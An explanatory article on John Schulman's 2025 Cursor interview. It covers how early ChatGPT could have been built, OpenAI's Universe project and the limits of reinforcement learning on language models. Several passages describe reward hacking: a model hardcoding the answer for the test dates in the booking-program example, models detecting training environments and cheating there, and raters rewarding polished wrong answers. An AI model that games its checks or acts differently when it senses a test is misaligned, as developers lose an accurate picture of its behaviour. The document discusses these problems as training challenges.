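# John Schulman's 2025 interview with Cursor on an earlier ChatGPT, failed projects, reinforcement learning and research organisations

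## The interview, the speaker and the training methods they discuss

On 17 December 2025 Cursor, a company that makes an AI tool for writing software, published a conversation with John Schulman titled "John Schulman on dead ends, scaling RL, and building research institutions". Schulman is a co-founder of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and now chief scientist of a younger AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The conversation runs for 51 minutes, according to the episode list of the *Cursor* podcast. It covers how early someone could have built a ChatGPT, why one OpenAI project failed, what RL on language models still lacks, and how to run a group of researchers.

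Cursor split the recording into sixteen chapters. The first, "Speedrunning ChatGPT", is the longest at more than nine minutes. Four technical chapters (on value functions, continual learning, brittle generalisation, and training models that produce answers together with models that check them) last about ten minutes in total, including a minute and a half on value functions. "Future of RL" lasts little more than a minute. Schulman therefore gives quick expert opinions on the technical questions, with little room for evidence. Most of the remaining time is about people and institutions: types of research manager, whether Bell Labs inspired OpenAI, how labs review work internally, what sort of person now becomes a researcher, and whether rival labs would coordinate if the world needed them to. Schulman also talks about his own working day and his use of AI in research.

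It is not clear who interviewed Schulman. The episode description does not name the interviewer, although Cursor often names the host in its descriptions. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, interviewed Patrick Collison of Stripe in July 2025, and Pod Engine's *Cursor* listing names Sualeh Asif and Sam Whitmore as the hosts of two episodes in 2026.

The recording is on YouTube, but no full transcript seems to circulate, and many readers will know the interview only from unsigned summaries. One of these, TeamDay's *John Schulman*, wrongly credits the conversation to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who was not involved. (Patel had interviewed Schulman in May 2024, which may explain the mistake.) Another summary, on the developers' news site daily.dev, contains no quotations but matches the gist of TeamDay's wherever the two overlap. The summaries are therefore reasonably reliable on the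 substance of what Schulman said, but less so on his phrasing, since TeamDay's quotations skip over passages and come with no transcript to check them against.

TeamDay also adds its own lessons, such as "The barrier was knowledge and conviction, not compute or team size." The summary writer based this conclusion on a narrower remark that a few people with full hindsight could have reached roughly that level in 2018 or 2019.

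### Schulman's authority and his interests

Schulman co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, shortly before finishing a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, as Kara Manke wrote for the university. In 2017 he was first author of the paper that introduced proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, the algorithm for which RL researchers know him best. An RL method improves a model by adjusting it towards whatever has just scored well, but too large an adjustment can badly damage what the model could already do. PPO limits how far a single update can move the model. Schulman had worked on an earlier method with the same aim and more mathematics behind it, but it was harder to combine with other parts of a training system. According to Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from John Schulman*, compiled from Schulman's papers, talks and interviews, OpenAI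 made PPO its default because it performed well and was easy to implement and tune.

Accounts of his part in ChatGPT differ slightly. Manke credits him with leading the reinforcement learning team that developed it. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, introduced him as the leader of the human feedback work that led to it, while Buteau says he helped lead that work. In August 2024 he left for Anthropic, a rival laboratory, saying he wanted to focus on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and return to hands-on research. He joined Thinking Machines in February 2025. TeamDay's *John Schulman* profile, which is separate from its summary, dates that move to 2024, which is another reason to treat the site with caution.

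Few people are better qualified than Schulman to discuss RL for language models, and he witnessed OpenAI's early years first-hand. He is also an interested party. He helped to found OpenAI, and he now works for a small laboratory that competes with much larger ones and sells a tool for training models. The idea that a handful of people with the right knowledge could have built ChatGPT before anyone else suits such a laboratory. That doesn't make it wrong, but it is a reason to check it against the technical record. He is presumably also not free to discuss some things about his two former employers.

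Cursor has its own interest in RL, which it uses to train coding models. In May 2025 some of its founders and researchers spent a whole podcast episode on the subject, including the choice of rewards and the prospect of scaling to millions of training environments. According to Stratechery's page on Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor tool, SpaceX has since acquired the company. Interviewers from Cursor probably ask better questions about RL than a generalist would, but they have little reason to ask whether the whole approach is a mistake.

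### From web text to an assistant

Schulman's claim about 2018 and 2019 concerns the recipe behind the first ChatGPT, which had three stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). His remarks on the present state of RL mostly concern a fourth stage that laboratories built up later, in which a model practises on tasks that a computer can mark. The stages are easier to tell apart if one question passes through all of them:

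*A hotel guest arrives on 3 March and leaves on 20 April. How many nights is the stay?*

The total is 48 nights, 29 in March and 19 in April. The usual mistake is to count the day of departure too, which gives 49.

The first stage is pretraining, which Schulman described on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 as training a model to imitate the content of the web, including computer code. Given a stretch of text, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that did come next. Training penalises confident wrong predictions heavily, which is why, as Schulman pointed out, the probabilities end up well calibrated. Of the continuations to which the model gives a 70% chance, roughly 70% turn out to be right.

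A pretrained model that receives the hotel question simply continues the page. It may write 48, or it may write 49, because many people on the web make that mistake. It may also write a second question, about a guest who arrives in June, because such questions often appear on worksheets with others like them. All of these continuations fit the training objective, which was to produce plausible documents.

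In supervised fine-tuning, people write examples of the behaviour they want, each a request followed by a good reply. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a much smaller body of text made up of these examples. After this stage, the model replies to the hotel question and stops. OpenAI began post-training InstructGPT, the early 2022 model that ChatGPT built on, with examples like these.

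According to Buteau, Schulman argued in a 2023 lecture that imitating experts' answers can teach a model to guess beyond what it knows. If the person who wrote the example worked out the nights on a calendar but typed only "48 nights", the training text contains the number but not the counting. A model that cannot count nights reliably will then learn to state numbers confidently, whether or not it can work them out.

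In RLHF, people judge answers instead of writing them. The model produces several replies to the hotel question and a person ranks them. "48 nights, 29 in March and 19 in April" might come first, a bare "48" second, and a reply of 49 last. A second model, the reward model, trains on many thousands of these rankings until it can predict which of two replies people would prefer, and it expresses the prediction as a score. During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty if the assistant drifts too far from the fine-tuned model it started as.

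Tuning can have a large effect. In the InstructGPT study, people preferred replies from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to replies from the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The comparison covered only the kinds of request in that study, but it is relevant to how small an early ChatGPT could have been because it shows that some of what users value in an assistant doesn't depend on size.

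RLHF depends on the quality of the human judgments used in training. A rater in a hurry, faced with a curt but correct 48 and a friendly, well-explained but wrong 49, may well choose the second, and the reward model will then learn to favour friendly explanations. Schulman has warned that people can prefer polished answers even when they are not the most truthful. Stricter instructions to raters do not reliably help. The rating instructions for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web and cited what it found, grew long, but Schulman says the more elaborate versions did not automatically produce a better model.

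In the fourth stage, a computer replaces the rater wherever it can check the result. Somebody stores the correct answer, 48, with the question, and a few lines of code compare it with the model's final answer. Suppose the model attempts the question sixteen times, writing out its reasoning each time, and ten attempts end in 48 and six in 49. Training then makes the steps in the ten successful attempts somewhat more likely and the steps in the other six less likely. The model becomes more likely to use ways of counting nights that lead to 48, even though nobody has shown it how to count them.

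This works only on questions that the model gets right some of the time. If all sixteen attempts fail or all sixteen succeed, they get the same reward, so there are no better attempts to reinforce. The check also covers only the final answer, so an attempt with two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

Researchers call this method RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It removes the problem of raters being charmed, but has its own form of over-optimisation, in which a model keeps raising its score without improving at what the score was supposed to measure. The researcher Nathan Lambert discussed how that failure differs between types of RL in the July 2025 podcast episode on which Web Directions' *The RLVR Revolution* is based. He also discussed the difficulty of designing rewards for code and of mixing several kinds of reward in one training run. In practice,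 laboratories combine the two kinds of RL and return to earlier steps, rather than running the four stages once in order. Schulman has described post-training (everything after pretraining) as a cycle in which a company releases a model, gathers new data, changes what it asks of its annotators and trains again.

### Policies, episodes and environments

The vocabulary of RL is older than language models. Suppose, in the hotel example again, that the booking program charges the guest for 49 nights and a model has to fix the program.

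The *policy* is the model itself, seen as a rule for choosing actions. Given everything that has happened so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next action, such as opening a file, changing a line, running the program or announcing that the work is done. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the first instruction to that announcement or a time limit. The *reward* is the attempt's score, here 1 if the program now charges the right amount for a set of test bookings and 0 if it doesn't. Each episode starts afresh with the same broken program.

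An *RL environment* is everything around the model that lets it practise in this way. Here it consists of a copy of the booking program, the commands the model can use, the computer's output after each command, the test bookings and the scoring rule. The question about the 48 nights was also an environment, but a minimal one, because the model could only answer. WebGPT falls between the two, since its model could issue search and navigation commands before it replied.

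Longer episodes make learning harder. The model may take two hundred actions to repair the program and receive a single number at the end, which doesn't show which actions helped. Value functions, which Schulman expects to come back into use, are one way to address this. The model can also earn the reward without fixing the bug. If every test booking runs from 3 March to 20 April, it can get full marks by adding a line that charges 48 nights for those two dates, and the program will still charge guests with other dates for one night too many.

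In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Cursor's coding model Composer 2, explained that a training environment has to resemble the real product as closely as possible because the model can sometimes detect that it is in an artificial one. It then tries tricks that raise its reward there and behaves differently from the way it does in use. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which worked with Cursor on the training, said, "RL is really good at encouraging cheating." A good environment therefore takes a lot of careful work, and a general-purpose agent needs a great many of them. OpenAI tried to collect video games and web tasks on a large scale as early as 2016 in a project called Universe, which Schulman describes in the interview as the right idea at the wrong time.

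## An early ChatGPT and a premature Universe

Schulman argues that a few people could have built something like ChatGPT well before OpenAI did, and that OpenAI's Universe project was a sound idea that came too soon. Much of his claim about ChatGPT can be tested with arithmetic. It is harder to judge whether Universe was premature or simply wrong, because almost any failed project looks premature once someone succeeds at something similar.

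### A few people in 2018

Schulman said that, with full hindsight, a few people could probably have reached the level of GPT-3.5, the model underneath the first ChatGPT, in 2018 or 2019. He compared the job with nanoGPT, a short program for training models like GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 language model), which Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, wrote alone. TeamDay gives two versions of the comparison. In one, nanoGPT took one person half a year on "one box", meaning a single server. The other leaves out the half-year. Neither makes clear whether the comparison refers to writing the program or running it. Either way, nanoGPT does only the pretraining, and the models people usually train with it are far weaker than GPT-3.5.

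Most of the ingredients existed by 2018. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind all these models. PPO and an influential early paper on learning from human preferences came out the same year. GPT-3 used nearly the same architecture as GPT-2, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it. Most of GPT-3's training text came from copies of the web that the Common Crawl archive made between 2016 and 2019.

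Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every training token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so training it took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-3.5, so this section uses the GPT-3 figure instead.

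NVIDIA (2018) advertised 125 trillion operations a second for its V100, the chip on which OpenAI later trained GPT-3. Chips are often idle while data is moved, so suppose each chip in an eight-V100 server averages 35% of that speed. In half a year the server would perform about 5.5 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/57 of the number used to train GPT-3.

Even 35% may be too high. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) puts the energy used to train GPT-3 at 1,287 megawatt-hours. At 35% of top speed, the training would have taken about two million chip-hours, which implies nearly 650 watts per chip, but a V100 draws roughly 300. The chips therefore probably ran for almost twice as long, at closer to 20%. The table gives both figures because a single server loses less time to passing data around than a large cluster does.

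| Model | Operations to pretrain | Eight-V100 servers needed for half a year, at 35% | The same, at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens) | 7.5 × 10²² | 14 | 24 |
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 57 | 100 |

One box was therefore roughly enough for a model that would have looked remarkable in 2018. The 2.7-billion-parameter model in the GPT-3 family beat Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG at predicting the last word of a passage when its prompt included some examples. GPT-3 itself was too large for one box, no matter how long the box ran, because its parameters alone take up about 350 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of eight V100s.

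Microsoft's Phi-3-mini is an example of how much computation later knowledge can save. It took about a quarter of GPT-3's computation to train, yet it comes close to GPT-3.5 on many tests. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) lists a score of 68.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 71.4% for a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5, and 82.5% against 78.1% on school-level maths problems. In theory, fourteen V100 servers could have trained Phi-3-mini in half a year.

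But its training text depended on language models more capable than any that existed in 2018. Microsoft used them to pick out web pages of high educational value and to write some of the text. A team with hindsight could have paid people to grade web pages and then trained a simple classifier to imitate them. Replacing the machine-written text would have been harder, and training a large model to write it would have used up the savings.

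Hindsight would also have reduced the computation needed. OpenAI chose to train a very large model on relatively little text, and research in 2022 showed that a smaller model trained on more text makes better use of the same computation. A team that knew this would have needed less computation than GPT-3 took, though probably more than Phi-3-mini, which suggests somewhere between a hundred and eight hundred V100s for half a year. The team would also have had little room for mistakes. When OpenAI found a bug in the filter meant to keep test questions out of GPT-3's training text, it could not afford to train the model again.

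A well-funded laboratory could have obtained that many chips in 2018, so Schulman's claim is plausible if his few people had a laboratory's budget. TeamDay's conclusion that computing power was not the barrier goes too far, because a person with one server could not have obtained that many.

### How much of ChatGPT was manners

"GPT-3.5 level" covers both what a model knows and how easy it is to use, and improving ease of use takes far less computation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, people preferred the tuned 175-billion-parameter model to the untuned GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When the untuned model's prompt included a few examples, the figure fell to 71%. Tuning therefore worked partly by bringing out abilities that GPT-3 already had but that ordinary users could not easily reach.

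The result that most favours Schulman is in the same paper: people preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the untuned GPT-3. A single V100 server running at 35% utilisation could have pretrained a model of that size in about eleven weeks. So with the right training method and enough human ratings, a tiny team in 2018 might have had an assistant that people preferred to untuned GPT-3 for everyday requests.

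A 2018 assistant on one server would have been pleasant to talk to but often wrong, because it would not have known very much. Even Phi-3-mini, which is three times as large and was trained on eleven times as much text, correctly answers only 64.0% of the questions in the trivia test TriviaQA, compared with 85.8% for GPT-3.5. Microsoft accepted this limitation and removed facts such as the results of particular football matches from the training data, to leave more of the small model's capacity for reasoning.

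### What full hindsight includes

Schulman's hypothetical team starts out convinced that a large language model tuned for conversation is worth building, but Schulman himself was not convinced in 2019. He told Patel in the 2024 interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that he believed in scaling and pretraining by the time of GPT-2 but was not sure that language models would change everything. He moved his own team to language models only after GPT-3.

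It also wasn't obvious that the product should be a chatbot. OpenAI's first tuned models followed written instructions, and the people labelling data for them had to judge whether a model had completed a text helpfully, which Schulman calls a poorly defined task. With chat, the labellers already had a sense of how a helpful robot should behave, so the model behaved more consistently. Schulman remembers Google's earlier chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, as mostly for fun. He arrived at the idea of chat through WebGPT, because people who ask a question usually want to ask another.

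Some of the knowledge was practical, such as how to stop a model from claiming abilities it lacked. Early versions of ChatGPT would say they had sent an email or called a taxi, and about thirty examples of the model explaining that it couldn't do such things were enough to correct the problem for many other abilities too. Schulman also told Patel that weaker models may need a lot of data for each skill, so a team with a small 2018 model could not have counted on fixing problems with so few examples. He thought outsiders could have come fairly close to ChatGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, but only through several rounds in which people corrected the model's own answers.

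So Schulman's claim depends at least as much on hindsight as on the few people. With hindsight, the team would have known which of many reasonable projects to drop, but no one they could have hired in 2018 had that knowledge.

### One file that does everything

Schulman also guessed that there may one day be a "demo scene" ChatGPT, a single file that scrapes the web and trains the whole model in a day. (The demo scene is a hobby in which programmers fit elaborate graphics and music into tiny programs.) In October 2025 Karpathy released a similar project, nanochat, which covers every step from raw text to a chat window in about 8,000 lines of code. Simon Willison reported in *nanochat* that four hours of training on a rented server with eight of NVIDIA's newer H100 chips, for about $100, produced a model that could hold a conversation. Twelve hours produced one slightly better than GPT-2.

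The price soon fell. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Karpathy showing that by January 2026, nanochat could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after about three hours of training, for $73. OpenAI's original training run in 2019 cost about $43,000, so the cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. A copy of the project's instructions on GitLink gives a lower cost, about $48. One script starts the entire process, although it relies on the rest of the code.

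But GPT-2 is much less capable than GPT-3.5. An H100 can perform roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second, so at 35% of that speed an eight-chip server would need about ten months to match the computation used to train Phi-3-mini. Finishing in a day would take about 310 servers and cost around $180,000 at nanochat's rental price. If costs kept falling 2.5-fold a year, that would drop to $73 after eight or nine years. Schulman's guess is reasonable as a forecast, but nanochat does not show that anyone could have trained a model at GPT-3.5's level on 2018 hardware.

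### What Universe was

OpenAI released Universe on 5 December 2016. Its announcement, *Universe* (2016), described software that let a learning program use a computer as a person does, by looking at the pixels on the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. Because the program needed no access to a game's or website's inner workings, OpenAI could in principle add any software to the collection. Universe began with about a thousand environments, including Atari games, a large set of Flash games, and 80 small browser exercises that ranged from clicking a particular button to replying to a message in a mock email program.

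OpenAI planned to train one agent on all of it. RL agents at the time started from scratch on each new task and, as OpenAI put it, twitched randomly through tens of millions of trials. OpenAI hoped that an agent trained on many tasks would gain knowledge and strategies it could reuse on unfamiliar ones. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, said in MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016) that the most important product would be general-purpose algorithms able to do this. Jack Clark (2016) wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter that OpenAI's effort suggested a new strategic contest over environments and computation, while conventional wisdom still favoured fixed datasets.

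By Schulman's account, the system was unwieldy and the models did not generalise. Some of the difficulties were already clear from the launch announcement. Universe ran in real time with varying delays, whereas a conventional simulator waits for the agent to choose its next move. It also could not read a game's score from memory, so OpenAI trained a separate neural network to read the number off the screen. Only about 100 of the 1,000 Flash games came with a reward.

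The early successes were narrow. An agent learned to win at Pong after an hour of training, at a speed human players could not handle, and RL also worked on several racing games. According to a news report from the launch, copied on MacSurfer, OpenAI had agents that carried over some of what they learned from one driving game to another. This is much more modest than transfer between a racing game and an email program would be.

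Web tasks were harder, since a website has no score. Karpathy, who led that part of Universe, described the problem to Patel in *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview. An agent that clicks and types at random almost never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Suppose booking a flight takes ten correct actions in a row, and the agent has twenty to choose from each time. Random choices will succeed about once in ten trillion attempts. An agent that already picks the right action 80% of the time will succeed about once in nine attempts, which is often enough for RL to improve it.

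Today's agents get this head start from pretraining, which exposes them to text about flights, forms and buttons before they try to book anything. Karpathy says Universe lacked this. He is more critical than Schulman and thinks the web project was so early that OpenAI should not have been working on it, and that the field's years of RL on games were a misstep.

### Whether Universe was early or wrong

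Training across large collections of environments has returned. Prime Intellect, an AI company whose researchers appear in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, runs a hub for sharing them. OpenAI had similarly asked game makers and programmers to contribute to Universe. Cursor trains its Composer models in environments that imitate a user's computer. Ashvin Nair, who moved from OpenAI to Cursor, told the podcast Latent Space in December 2025 that the goal is to bring all of a programmer's work into RL training, including reading logs and fixing bugs.

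The new version also differs from Universe in its starting point and its aims. Cursor started Composer from an open model that had already been pretrained, and it wants a specialist, whereas Universe was supposed to produce a generalist. According to Sequoia Capital, Cursor and its partner Fireworks reasoned that a model has limited capacity and that devoting all of it to software engineering would make the model better and cheaper to run. Sutskever expected broad experience to carry over to new tasks. Nair instead wants to add economically useful tasks to the training itself because, according to Web Directions' summary of the episode, the gains from RL are uneven on tasks outside it. Developers now collect environments partly because transfer is still limited.

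Schulman's view has better support in the details of the 2016 announcement. OpenAI had found it extremely useful to have agents imitate recordings of people before switching to RL. Imitation could solve some browser tasks that RL alone could not. Laboratories now also train agents by imitation before RL, but they use a vast amount of human writing instead of a limited set of recorded clicks. OpenAI was also right that agents needed general knowledge of the world before they could learn new tasks quickly. It looked for that knowledge in games, but text turned out to be a much easier source.

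"Too early" fairly describes the plan to train one agent in many environments through a common interface, but it is too generous a description of the belief that games could supply the general knowledge. Calling a failed project early requires naming the missing piece and showing that the project works once it is added. Universe meets that standard only in part, because the missing piece, a pretrained language model, contributes so much that the result is arguably a different idea. In his reported remarks, Schulman does not explain why the gap was a decade long, and someone judging Universe in 2018 could not have known whether it would ever close.

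Being early also has a downside. TheZvi notes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that focused effort can push a premature project some way before it stalls, as happened with Atari and Universe, but suggests that waiting may be better when something is extremely hard.

Schulman does not treat Universe as unusual, and said it may even be the norm for a project never to join the main branch of the technology's development. The main branch is also not easy to recognise from inside a laboratory. In 2024 he told Patel that after GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, its first instruction-following versions impressed everyone at OpenAI, and people there forgot about chat for a while. He called chat an "alternative branch". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

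## What reinforcement learning on language models still lacks

Several of the weaknesses Schulman discussed with Cursor arise because RL relies on a single score at the end of each attempt, and that score exists only for tasks that somebody has built a check for.

### Value functions

The basic training method, the policy gradient, changes the probability of each action according to its advantage, meaning how much better things turned out than expected:

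change in parameters ∝ Σ A(t) ∇ log π(a(t) | s(t))

Here π(a(t) | s(t)) is the probability the model gave to action a(t) in situation s(t), and A(t) is the advantage. ∇ marks the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. A negative advantage moves them the other way.

Computing an advantage means comparing a result with an expected result. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that largely replaced value functions in RL on language models, uses the average reward from the model's attempts at the same task as the expected result. If two of eight attempts to repair the hotel's booking program succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Every word of a successful attempt then gets an advantage of +0.75, and every word of a failed one gets -0.25.

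A failed attempt may still contain good work. Suppose the model finds the faulty line, replaces it with a rule that works only in March, and announces that it has finished. A value function is a model trained to estimate, partway through, the reward still to come. It might give 0.25 at the start, 0.8 once the model has found the fault and 0.1 after the bad edit. The one-step error compares each estimate with the next, adding any reward r received in between:

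error = r + V(next) - V(now)

| Action | V(now) | V(next) | Reward | One-step error | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the faulty line | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0 | +0.55 | -0.25 |
| Writes the bad rule | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | -0.70 | -0.25 |
| Announces that it has finished | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | -0.10 | -0.25 |

The three errors add up to -0.25, which is how far the attempt fell below the average. GRPO assigns that whole amount to every action, including the discovery of the fault, whereas the value function attributes the shortfall mainly to the edit.

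The errors add up to -0.25 even when the intermediate estimates are wrong. If the value function had given 0.25, 0.1 and 0.6, the errors would have been -0.15, +0.50 and -0.60. Training would have discouraged finding the fault and encouraged the bad edit, which is worse than blaming everything equally. In 2015 Schulman and colleagues published generalised advantage estimation, which blends the one-step errors with what happens later in the attempt and so depends less on any single estimate. He expects value functions, a technique he helped to develop, to return as tasks grow longer.

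The main obstacle to using value models is reliability. Shan, Zhong and colleagues write in *Bringing Value Models Back* that developers often avoid these models because they are hard to train dependably. They blame this partly on the usual design, which has to produce an estimate in one step, and propose a model that generates text first. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, writes in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that researchers have tried value functions on language models, but GRPO-style methods still do better. Millidge argues that more computation can average out noise but cannot remove systematic errors, which easily damage a heavily trained model. A value function reduces noise but risks introducing such errors.

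Longer tasks make updates noisier, and in the worst case the variance of an update grows with the square of the number of tokens. ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Agent Tasks* describes how the company General Reasoning uses value models for this reason. But training can become unstable even when tasks aren't very long. In *Variance Reduction for Long-Horizon LLM-RL*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on problems that allowed at most five turns, and the comparison methods collapsed during training. They addressed this with a better baseline, so a value model isn't the only possible remedy.

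Ilya Sutskever made a similar forecast a few weeks before Schulman, in an interview with Patel titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said a chess player who loses a piece does not have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Likewise, a model that abandons a line of reasoning after a thousand steps could learn at once not to start down it. Patel objected that a programmer often has a wrong idea and then recovers, which makes unfinished work hard to judge. Sutskever thought deep learning could manage it, but he also said that anything a value function makes possible is possible without one, "just more slowly". For very long tasks, learning without one could be too slow to be worth paying for. According to Millidge, value functions had not yet made a comeback by mid-2026.

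### How little one episode teaches

A pass-or-fail result carries one bit of information on average when both outcomes are equally likely, and less otherwise. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average is about 0.08 bits, because failure is almost certain. An essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website defines information per operation as attempts per operation times information per attempt. Both are low in RL, the first because a single attempt can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

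The philosopher Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that RL gives a model far less information per token than pretraining does. He estimates that GPT-4 has about three bits of storage for each token of its pretraining text, roughly enough to store all the information in the training signal. An RL episode of 10,000 tokens that yields one bit provides about 30,000 times less information per token.

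Schulman and his colleagues had used similar arithmetic for a different purpose in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing the original and training a small add-on. They reasoned that a very small add-on should be able to hold the little information that RL supplies. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. Training the smallest add-on, which had three million parameters, worked as well as training the whole model, within the experiment's noise. Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning and so benefits from this result, but the experiment is simple enough for others to repeat.

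They applied the same reasoning to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model that learned reasoning through RL. Its 5.3 million training episodes could have conveyed at most 5.3 million bits, or less than 0.7 megabytes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training took 100,000 chip-hours, which works out at no more than about 53 bits per chip-hour.

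Whether 53 bits is a small amount to learn depends on what the model already knows. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 training runs in which a learner had to memorise a random number. A learner shown the number needs one episode, while one told only whether its guess is right needs more as the range grows. A pretrained model answering the hotel question needs less feedback because it already has two ways of counting nights, and one bit is enough to choose between them.

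This is essentially how Millidge answers Ord, whose reasoning he initially accepted. Pretraining supplies far more bits, but most of them concern wording that doesn't affect whether the task succeeds, while RL's single bit is only about success. As evidence, he cites two results that are the opposite of what counting bits would predict. RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, and it beats fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts, even though fine-tuning provides a signal on every token.

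RL is still limited in what it can teach, as Ord argued. Millidge accepts that RL could not teach a model language from scratch, and that a model must succeed sometimes before RL can improve it. Laboratories therefore add "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and RL that trains the model on examples of the behaviour they want. Some of the progress that people credit to RL probably comes from this stage.

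### Scaling curves and their ceilings

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours finding out how performance changes as RL gets more computation. They fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A - R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of test problems the model solves after an amount of computation C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling on that share, C_mid is the computation that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. When B is 2, which is close to a measured value, three times C_mid gives 90% of the possible gain and ten times gives 99%.

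They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of one run, and it accurately predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling also depended on the training recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and beat the smaller one's results with a sixth of the RL computation. So a flattening curve shows that a particular combination of model, dataset and recipe has little improvement left, and a laboratory can respond by changing any of the three.

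The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which makes prediction easier. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tried predicting results on other kinds of task. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and used them to predict results up to step 350, which takes nearly twice the computation. The predictions held up well in mathematics but were less reliable in coding and planning.

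They also fitted a second curve, which rises by a fixed amount each time computation doubles and never levels off. Meta reported gains of this kind on training tasks for its 2026 model Muse Spark. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, a model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the curve with no ceiling, while one trained on mathematics and code flattened out. A laboratory therefore cannot judge from a good early fit how far it is from the ceiling.

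### Brittle generalisation

Sutskever gave Patel an example that fits Nair's view that the gains from RL stay close to the training tasks. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Another practises for only 100, does nearly as well, and is likely to have the better career. Sutskever said that models resemble the first student, and that developers make this worse when they choose training tasks that look like the tests they want their models to pass.

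Schulman's position is less definite. In September 2026 he joined Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, for a discussion hosted by Patel. According to the partial transcript published by journalist 张 (Zhang) in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Schulman said the whole field relies on generalisation and that it is hard to predict when it will occur. He said some of the most important advances were kinds of generalisation that nobody had good reason to expect. One of his examples was that training models on checkable tasks also improves them on tasks that are harder to check.

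The experiments by Cheng and colleagues fit Schulman's view better than a strict version of Nair's. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 maths problems, with 16 attempts at each problem in a batch. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not improve its results on every task. So some gains transfer to other tasks, but the training data alone is not enough to predict which ones.

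RL also changed the variety of the models' solutions. On 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of distinct methods Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Less variety can accompany a higher success rate on the first try but a lower chance of ever finding an answer. If only one method solves a problem and the original model uses it 1% of the time, the model will almost certainly succeed within 1,024 attempts. If RL cuts that frequency to 0.01%, the chance falls to about 10%. Cheng and colleagues often saw this pattern in mathematics. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, Qwen's success rose both on one attempt, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and within 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%.

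About one in eight of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that RL produced new methods, because a method the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Schulman described a similar narrowing in creative writing, where models trained with RL keep reusing the same themes and character names.

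Developers have mostly responded by training on more of the tasks they care about, which is Nair's approach on a much larger scale. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes laboratories buying RL environments by the thousand, each built around a particular job such as a cross-border company buyout.

### Continual learning

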